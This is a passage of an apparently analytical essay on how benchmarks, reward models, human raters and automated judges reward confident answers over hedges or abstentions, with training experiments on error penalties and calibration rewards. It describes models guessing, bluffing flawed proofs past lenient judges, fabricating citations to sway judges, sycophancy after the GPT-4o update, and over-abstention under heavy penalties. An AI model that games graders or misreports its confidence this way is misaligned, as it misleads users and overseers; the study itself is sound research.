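Ravikumar's claim that these four benchmarks dominate leaderboards is out of date for three of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tabulates nine capability benchmarks that developers report for leading models. These include MMLU and its variants but not HellaSwag, HumanEval or GSM8K. In the survey, almost all leading developers reported results on benchmarks such as MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench. Much of the Nature audit therefore still applied to the models surveyed, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

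Two of the ten audited benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, also appear in announcements from late 2026. The software company Vellum reports that OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra include 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, include 74.2% on the same exam with tools.

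A model that already scores high gains little from guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer would need to know about 94.7% of the answers to score 96%. Its guesses would add only 1.3 points, compared with 10 points for the model that knows 60%. Guessing could still add more on Humanity's Last Exam, where these two models missed between a quarter and nearly half of the questions.

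Other launch results come from newer benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. None is among the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, although one, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combines several evaluations.

### Agentic and workplace benchmarks

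Many newer benchmarks are agentic, meaning that the model has to complete a task over many steps, usually with software tools. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the same model on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well it operates a computer. Other benchmarks are meant to represent paid work more broadly. According to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GDPval and Agents' Last Exam cover fields selected by share of the economy or from a standard classification of occupations.

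Neither audit covers these benchmarks, and a success rate alone doesn't show how they score an admission of failure. On the OSWorld tasks that Astra didn't complete, it might have told the user it was stuck or reported success. The difference would matter a great deal to an employer, but both responses could receive the same score.

The credit a model gets for admitting it can't do a task depends on the grading method. If the grader checks only the finished product, as in SWE-bench, "I couldn't do this" scores zero, the same as a broken file. If a judge marks the work against a list of requirements, an incomplete report with some invented figures might earn partial credit that an honest admission would not. WildBench's instructions already allow something similar for chat. Workplace benchmarks have different instructions, so each must be checked for this flaw, and the conclusion about the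 ten older benchmarks may not apply to them.

An agentic benchmark can reward admissions of failure if it includes tasks that the model should decline. Ravikumar describes one called SimpleToolHalluBench, in which some requests come with no tool and others with only an irrelevant one. The model should decline these requests rather than pretend it has the right tool. This works because the designers know in advance which tasks are impossible. Admitting failure on a difficult but possible task is harder to credit fairly, because a model could earn that credit by giving up early.

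### When a wrong attempt does little harm

A score of zero for "I don't know" does more harm on some benchmarks than on others. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry. The right error penalty *L* for a benchmark depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do in use.

For code that a program can test, the harm from a wrong answer, *L*, may be close to zero, because a bad attempt fails the tests and the model can try again. HumanEval's usual measure, pass@k, even counts a problem as solved if any one of *k* attempts passes. When *L* is near 0, the confidence threshold is too, so binary grading gives roughly the right incentive. The same is true of many IFEval instructions, because a reader can easily see whether, for example, a summary contains commas.

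This argument depends on good tests. SWE-bench supplies tests for its 2,294 problems, but a programmer who asks for a new feature may have none that cover it. If a model then confidently reports that a broken feature works, the programmer could spend hours checking it or release a faulty product. An early admission of failure would be more useful, yet SWE-bench scores a wrong repair and a statement of uncertainty the same.

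Factual questions seldom come with such a check. Someone who asks a model about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer and may act on a wrong one. The case for an error penalty is therefore strongest on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The audit counts these the same as SWE-bench and IFEval, so its figure of nine out of ten is a better measure of how common binary grading is than of how much harm it does.

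### How widely developers have adopted hallucination tests

Developers could offset these incentives by giving equal prominence to benchmarks that measure false statements, but few have done so. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that two earlier benchmarks, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, had struggled to gain wide adoption among researchers and developers. It described several newer ones, including SimpleQA and two that check whether a model's answer is faithful to a document. On one of these two, the Hughes leaderboard for summaries, the best models already appeared close to scoring too high to be told apart.

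A year later, Stanford HAI examined nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, including SimpleQA, and found that developers still hadn't published most of the results for the leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of them. Independent evaluators didn't fill the gap, because the vast majority of their tests measured reasoning, coding, mathematics or work with images and other media.

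A developer with a blank entry may still have considered the problem. The survey notes that developers run internal tests but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. Those private results could influence which model a company releases, but they can't improve its position on a public leaderboard, so the more accurate model still gets the publicity.

A hallucination benchmark also doesn't help much if the developer reports only accuracy. The 2025 survey reproduces SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and abstained on 0.9%, while o1-mini answered 8.1% correctly and abstained on 28.5%. GPT-4o-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but it gave wrong answers to about 90% of the questions, compared with about 63% for o1-mini.

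Interest in benchmarks that subtract points for errors may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put the model's low hallucination score in its headline, citing one such benchmark, AA-Omniscience. One headline is weak evidence of a wider change, but it shows that a company can get publicity from a score that doesn't reward every guess.

### From scoring rules to developers' decisions

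An audit can show how much credit a benchmark gives for an abstention, but not how much developers care about the score. The results of the audit of ten benchmarks would have been the same whether every company trained directly for GPQA accuracy or none looked at GPQA until after release.

Binary grading on a leaderboard mainly affects which model a developer chooses to release. It affects training only when the benchmark or its scoring rule is also used in training, as sometimes happens with GSM8K. Ravikumar treats the decision about how the product should behave as separate, and a developer may train the product for honesty even if that makes it somewhat less accurate.

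The size of the incentive to guess also varies with the model. On benchmarks with identical rules, guessing might add 10 points to one model's score and 1.3 to another's. A company might give up the 1.3 points in exchange for far fewer errors. To find out whether companies do this, researchers would need the accuracy and error rates of the candidate versions a company rejected.

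## Preference studies: how human raters and automated judges reward a confident style

When a grader reads only the final answer, hedging doesn't affect the score. When answers are compared, the rater or judge sees all the wording, so hedging can affect which answer wins. Experiments that change only the wording show that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, often much lower. Automated judges vary more. Some also penalize hedging, while recent ones mostly ignore it when one answer is right and the other is wrong. The evidence on human raters is more limited and suggests a much smaller effect.

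### From a choice between two answers to a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank systems, also underlies most reward models. Instead of a strength for each system, it now needs a reward *r* for each answer, which is the natural logarithm of the answer's strength. The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

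Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train a reward model on such choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 point higher than the rejected one's, and 1.31 if it is 1 point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty.

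Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in a hedge and choose the plain version 55% of the time. This corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.2, but it can have a large effect on the assistant. During training, developers usually penalize the assistant for departing from its original behavior, and a number called *β* sets the strength of the penalty. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*, this training ideally multiplies the original probability of each answer by e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

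With *β* at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the plain version over the hedged one by about seven. A model that had hedged half the time would hedge about 12% of the time. With *β* at 0.02, the value in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the factor is over 20,000 and the hedge practically disappears. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but the formula shows how a slight preference among raters could lead a model to drop the hedge almost every time.

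### Removing the effect of length and formatting

Raters may favour a longer answer even when it is no better. Analysts can estimate this effect by adding a style term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> + *g* × *d*)</sup>)

Here *d* measures the difference in style between the two answers, and *g* is the weight raters give to that difference. Analysts estimate *g* from the votes. In the simplest version, *d* is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

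Suppose system A wins 65% of its comparisons with system B when A's answer is longer, but only 45% when it is shorter. The log-odds are 0.62 and −0.20. Their midpoint, 0.21, is the difference in strength between the systems, and half the gap between the two log-odds, 0.41, is *g*. If A writes the longer answer in 90% of comparisons, its raw win rate is 63%. Without the length term, the formula gives 55%, so most of A's lead came from length.

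Chatbot Arena's style control applies this kind of correction to length and to formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate similarly estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. Neither correction includes a term for hedges, so a system that gains votes by sounding sure keeps them unless its confident answers also differ in length or layout. Style control also does not address the private testing that Singh and colleagues describe.

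A length correction can also remove too much, because some long answers are better for being more complete, and the votes alone don't show how much of their advantage comes from the extra content. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found signs of overcorrection in reward models. For school-level math problems, they paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, then padded the correct one to about 477 words. The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance on the original pairs but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to discourage long-windedness, became more likely to score the wrong answer higher after the padding.

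Penalizing long answers can make a model overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points in proportion to each answer's length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing a bias from preference training and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out this kind of side effect.

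### Human raters

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets used to train an open reward model for a bias against uncertainty. It counted hedges and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", in the chosen and rejected texts. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly less common in the chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. The raters therefore leaned toward plain statements and showed no preference for emphatic ones. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and one of the four datasets is synthetic, so the figures don't reflect human judgement alone.

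These counts also can't show whether raters disliked the hedges themselves or wrong answers. In a test of several models, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. A rater who couldn't check the facts would choose the correct answer more often by favouring the unhedged one, so raters who cared only about accuracy could produce the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found.

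People can look past hedges when they have the correct answer to check against. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which nine people marked 100 answers as correct or incorrect against a reference. Three people saw the answers in plain wording, three saw them with expressions of certainty, and three saw them with hedges. Accuracy was 87.3% in the first two groups and 87.0% in the third. The test was small, and it measured judgements of correctness rather than preference.

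### What readers do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also tested how wording affects trust. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the start of a reply from an AI system, such as "I think it's...". Participants had to decide whether to rely on the system or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty or was a plain statement, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it contained a hedge. Readers take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model doesn't have to claim certainty to be trusted.

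Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds of a game in which they saw the full reply and then found out whether relying on it had been right. Players gained 1 point for relying on a correct answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and got 0 for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong, so a player who always trusted the system would finish with 0 points.

When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. This is good evidence that hedges help people when they match the system's accuracy.

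Another group played with a system that worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. Players relied on these wrong answers 73% of the time. Even in the rounds where the wording matched the accuracy, they made the right choice only 86% of the time. They also began to trust hedged answers more often, although every hedged answer in this version was wrong. A system that instead hedged five correct answers did less lasting damage. Its players scored 66% in the misleading rounds but 98% in the later ones.

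The game was simple, all the participants were in the United States, and the team excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless players. The result still suggests a problem with training assistants on one-off choices between answers. The players learned how useful a hedge was because they found out which answers were wrong. A rater who only compares two answers may never find out whether either is wrong, and so has less reason to reward the one that gave a useful warning.

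### Reward models

Reward models penalize hedges far more than one would expect from the small differences in the raters' choices. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capitals, each followed by the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The average reward was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with the average plain score would beat one with the average hedged score 99.7% of the time. The openings contained no answer, so they were rather unnatural, but the reward model was responding only to their wording.

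Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence scores instead of confident wording. They took answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with a confidence of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the benchmark labelled the answer good or bad. When the team gave the good answers low confidence and the bad answers high confidence, the reward models rated the bad answers higher much more often than before.

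Fein and colleagues updated these tests with five reward models, including the one then ranked first on a leading benchmark. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on four sets of questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

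All five reward models broke this order by scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. More seriously, they picked the correct answer less often when it contained a hedge and the wrong one didn't, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average. One of the five was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, but the other four are newer, so the bias isn't limited to an outdated system.

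The newer reward models tend to score confident answers somewhat higher when the confidence is justified. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the level with the highest reward matched the reward model's own accuracy. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the best model reached 0.35 and the OpenAssistant model 0.001.

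The team could also remove much of the hedge penalty without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, then removed the part along the difference between the two averages. The reward models became more accurate on hedged correct answers, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. They still tended to score plain answers higher on questions they judged correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The penalty therefore seems to be a fairly simple reaction to wording that developers can separate from the judgement of content. Developers can also correct the penalty by retraining the reward model.

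### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Agreement with the user was harder to remove than the hedge penalty. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The method that reduced the hedge penalty couldn't reduce this agreement without causing other problems, such as less agreement with correct suggestions.

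In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

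The case is direct evidence that user approval can change a released model's style, because OpenAI itself attributed the change partly to user feedback. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and a sycophantic model may also lack confidence, abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Sycophancy and overconfidence overlap when a model endorses a user's false belief without reservation.

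### Automated judges and hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedges or expressions of certainty to answers without changing their content. In the first part, a judge uses a reference answer to mark a single reply as correct or incorrect. In the second, the judge has to pick the correct reply from a pair. The table gives results for correct answers by GPT-4 in the first part and for all pairs in the second. The wrong reply in each pair never has added hedges or expressions of certainty.

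| Judge | Accepts correct answer, plain | Accepts correct answer, hedged | Picks correct reply, both plain | Picks correct reply when it is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

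Every judge picked the correct reply less often when it contained a hedge. The effect was generally smaller for more capable judges, but GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct hedged answers in the first part, even though it had the reference answer. Such errors would discourage hedging even under binary grading.

Expressions of certainty didn't help either. GPT-4o picked the correct reply 90.9% of the time when that reply expressed certainty, compared with 93.3% when both replies were plain. Plain wording also did best with the human raters. Some of the added phrases were odd. One reply states that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, and another hedges about whether 53 is the first prime number above 50. A judge of overall quality could fairly mark both down, but the judge's task in EMBER is only to assess correctness.

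The bias against hedged answers was much larger when neither reply was necessarily wrong. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time with hedges added. When the hedged reply was correct and the other was wrong, the same judge still picked the hedged one 72% of the time. Wording seems to matter most when the content doesn't decide the result, as often happens when two capable models answer the same request.

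Newer judges do better on questions with a clear answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 500 correct answers in hesitant wording with wrong answers in assertive wording. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Adding a warning about confident phrasing to the judge's instructions raised the two lower figures to about 96%, so wording probably caused some of those two models' errors. The paper doesn't report results for the same pairs in neutral wording, so the full size of the effect is unclear.

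Invented evidence was far more persuasive than assertive wording. When the wrong answers came with made-up citations and academic jargon, Claude picked the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss 71.2% and Gemma 51.0%, which is about chance. A model that hallucinates a source can therefore make a false claim look better supported without using any words that express certainty. Warning the judges about false authority helped, but Gemma still chose the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

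Benchmark designers can also increase or reduce the reward for confidence by changing only the judge's instructions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and compared three judging prompts. The judge's chance of choosing that answer rose by at most 2 percentage points under one prompt, by 4 to 11 points under the ordinary prompt, and by 8 to 14 points under a third. The study attributes the largest increases to scoring criteria such as fluency and authority, which can reward an assertive tone.

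Language model judges respond to tone even in long technical documents. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each in both a more confident and a more cautious style, with instructions to keep the claims and evidence unchanged. Six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the papers. Confident wording had a strong and consistent effect on the reviews, while differences between native and non-native styles of English mattered much less.

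The cautious versions differed more from the original papers than the confident ones did. The originals had about 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 in the cautious versions and 0.8 in the confident ones. The confident versions gained only about one extra expression of certainty per 1,000 words. Much of the difference in scores could therefore be a penalty for heavy hedging, which would fit the results for reward models. The cautious versions also scored lowest on an automated check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, though this rose to 0.935 when the team removed the hedges and expressions of certainty before checking. Some of the rewrites may have slightly weakened the claims themselves.

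### Flawed proofs that pass

A mathematical proof is harder to judge than a short factual answer, because the judge must check every step. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt 272 university-level problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Seven automated judges then graded the same proofs, and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass.

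The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs the experts failed, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable judge overall, passed 38.0% of them. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, at 72.2%, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones.

Lenient judges weaken the case for abstaining, even on a test that penalizes errors. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a fail costs 1. The confidence threshold is then 50% with a perfect judge, but only about 19% with one that also passes 38% of flawed proofs. With a judge as lenient as Maverick, even a proof that the model knows is wrong has a 75% chance of passing, so the model would score best by never abstaining. (This assumes that the judge passes every sound proof and that a deliberate bluff is no easier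 to spot than an honest mistake.)

*QEDBENCH* doesn't establish that a confident style caused the leniency, because nobody varied the wording of the proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, which would account for less than 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no correlation and still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. Leniency also depended on the subject. Maverick's scores in combinatorics were on average 0.36 above the experts', while DeepSeek-V3 was harsher than the experts in complex analysis. The judges' failure to find errors may explain much of the leniency. Either way, a model writing a proof has an incentive not to admit a gap, because a proof that looks complete often passes despite a hidden gap, and admitting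 the gap would put that pass at risk.

### What preference data can't show about a model's tone

If every hedged answer in a dataset is also wrong, raters' choices could reflect either a preference for accuracy or a dislike of hedging. Lamparth and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. Separating the two explanations requires pairs of answers with the same content but different wording, and most preference datasets contain few such pairs.

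The Bradley–Terry formula also discards information about the answers' absolute quality. Adding 5 to the rewards of both answers doesn't change the predicted choice. When a rater picks the better of two invented answers, the data record which one the rater preferred, but not whether the rater would have preferred "I don't know". Finding that out would require a comparison in which one of the answers is an abstention.

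Automated judges that score several qualities separately don't fully avoid these limits. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a change in style can raise all of a judge's scores in the same proportions as real improvement would, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Cole constructed an example in which two versions of a model had identical grades on seven criteria but an estimated 18-point difference in accuracy. Searches among actual model outputs didn't find such an exact match, so it may be rare in practice, but the example shows why developers need to check rising judge scores against independent evidence.

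Comparing models at different stages of training comes closer to showing what shapes their tone. Zhou and colleagues found that early versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while versions with preference training used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of open models before and after preference training. On a multiple-choice test, the earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores.

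These comparisons make preference training a likely cause, but they don't show that raters wanted the change. In the datasets Zhou and colleagues examined, raters favoured plain statements over emphatic ones, so their choices don't explain why the trained models said "I'm certain" more often than they hedged. Lamparth and colleagues' training run without a length penalty used a reward model that penalizes hedges, yet confidence didn't change. However, the run started from a finished assistant, so earlier training may have already removed most of the hedges.

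Commercial models pose a further problem because outsiders rarely see the preference data. The models' tone could also come from the example answers they imitated, from rewards for correct final answers, or from a company's decision that its product should sound direct. To isolate the effect of raters' preferences, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on data that differ only in how often raters chose the hedged answer.

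## Training experiments: what happens to confidence when the reward changes

The most direct way to test whether scoring changes a model is to train copies of it with different rewards and keep everything else the same. Several teams have done this with small open models. The copies almost stop saying "I don't know" when the reward treats it like a wrong answer. Penalizing wrong answers makes them much rarer but usually reduces the number of correct answers too, and in one run the model stopped answering altogether.

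### Before and after post-training

The worry that post-training damages calibration goes back to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training makes them less so even when it improves their accuracy.

Comparing a model before and after post-training doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the model also learns to imitate example answers and use a chat format, and the format itself can affect its confidence. The same paper cites evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

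*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares four released versions of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model: the base model and the versions that followed imitation, preference training and training with verifiable rewards. The model's probabilities for the first token of its answer became more concentrated at each stage. This change began in the imitation stage, which uses no reward, although the paper attributes confident hallucinations to reward optimization. Each later stage changed both the data and the training method, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

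### When "I don't know" counts as a mistake

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies each of two finished assistants, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the reward. One copy of each got +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. This is binary grading on a different scale, so the incentive to guess is the same. The other copy got +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which corresponds to an error penalty *L* of 1.

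The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. The last column is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three levels | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
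| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward eliminated Llama's abstentions. For every 100 questions, the model gave about 5 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones, so its score on an accuracy leaderboard would improve. The three-level reward cut Llama's errors by more than half, while its correct answers fell by only about 1 per 100 questions. Qwen also made fewer errors but lost more correct answers, about 4 of its 23 per 100 questions.

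The pattern was similar when the models could also read retrieved documents. Llama got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong when trained with the binary reward, and 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong when trained with the three-level reward.

Wei and colleagues used a group procedure like the one in Olmo 3, which is why one extra reward level matters so much. In the earlier example of two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the binary reward made the abstention less likely. With −1 for each error, the average reward is −0.375. The abstention's reward of 0 is above that average, so the abstention becomes more likely. If five answers were correct and two wrong, the average would be +0.375 and the abstention would become less likely.

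With a penalty of 1, the group average is therefore above zero only when more than half of the model's answers to that question are correct. For any penalty *L*, the share of correct answers must exceed *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the confidence threshold *t*. The procedure applies this threshold automatically, using the model's actual success rate on each question rather than its self-reported confidence.

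Models can learn to guess without a reward. Wei and colleagues also trained copies only to imitate the reference answers. That version of Llama answered every question and got 75.2% of them wrong, a higher error rate than the version trained with the binary reward. Every training example contained an answer, so the model was never shown when to decline.

### Changing the size of the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty for errors from 0 to 20 instead of fixing it at 1, and trained a separate copy of a model with each penalty. They began with Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. The prompt always allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

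With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of the test puzzles and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, and the remaining 3% or so of its answers were wrong or badly formatted. The copies with penalties from 1 to 10 abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so they weren't abstaining at random. The run without a penalty used slightly different training settings to keep its answers in the required format, so comparisons with it are slightly less controlled than those among the other copies.

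The team then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics. The scores below are per 100 problems and are calculated from the reported shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at *L* = 0 | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
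| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these copies scores highest under the penalty it trained with. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by one point, which is a small loss even for a developer who cares about leaderboards. The penalty of 10 prevented about 9 errors per 100 problems but lost about 26 correct answers, which is worthwhile only where an error does several times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

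Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on medical exam questions, and also on a second medical dataset that the model hadn't trained on.

Developers would probably prefer one model that adapts to the penalty over a separate model for each penalty. The team tried to train one by varying the penalty during training and including it in the prompt. The resulting model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the varied ones, did slightly better. Stating a penalty had even less effect on 11 finished models without such training.

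### When models abstain too much

At a penalty of 20, the logic-puzzle model abstained on everything. This was a failure of training, even though the confidence threshold for answering was above 95%, because a model of the same size could do much better. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. Scored with a penalty of 20, it averaged +0.56 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for abstaining on everything.

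The copy with a penalty of 10 also nearly stopped attempting puzzles. About 80 steps into training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that share had fallen to 10%. A likely explanation is that abstaining earns more reward than attempting early on, when the model still gets many puzzles wrong. As long as it attempts a few, the correct answers earn more than the abstentions, and training shifts it back toward answering. If it stops completely, every response in a group earns the same reward, so the training procedure has nothing to learn from.

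Teaching abstention by imitation can also make a model abstain too often. In their test of R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers from the model for each training question and, if none was correct, trained it to answer "I don't know". Qwen's errors fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. The three-level reward produced a similar number of errors and almost twice as many correct answers. R-Tuning was also inconsistent. With retrieved documents, the Llama version abstained on only 11% of the questions and got 48.8% wrong.

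A model sometimes abstains on problems it can solve. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 to try again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its error rate also rose, but by much less.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

A model that abstains gives the user nothing to work with. An alternative is to let it answer and reward it for reporting how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer, and used the reward

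*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model reports a confidence of 0.3, it gets 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an expected reward of 0.09. If it reports 0.9, it gets 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an expected reward of −0.27. A binary reward doesn't depend on the reported confidence, so its expected value is 0.3 in both cases.

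For any true probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The remaining term, *p*², increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other penalties for miscalibration don't necessarily preserve the second incentive. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared term, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 gets 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, encourage this strategy, particularly in larger models.

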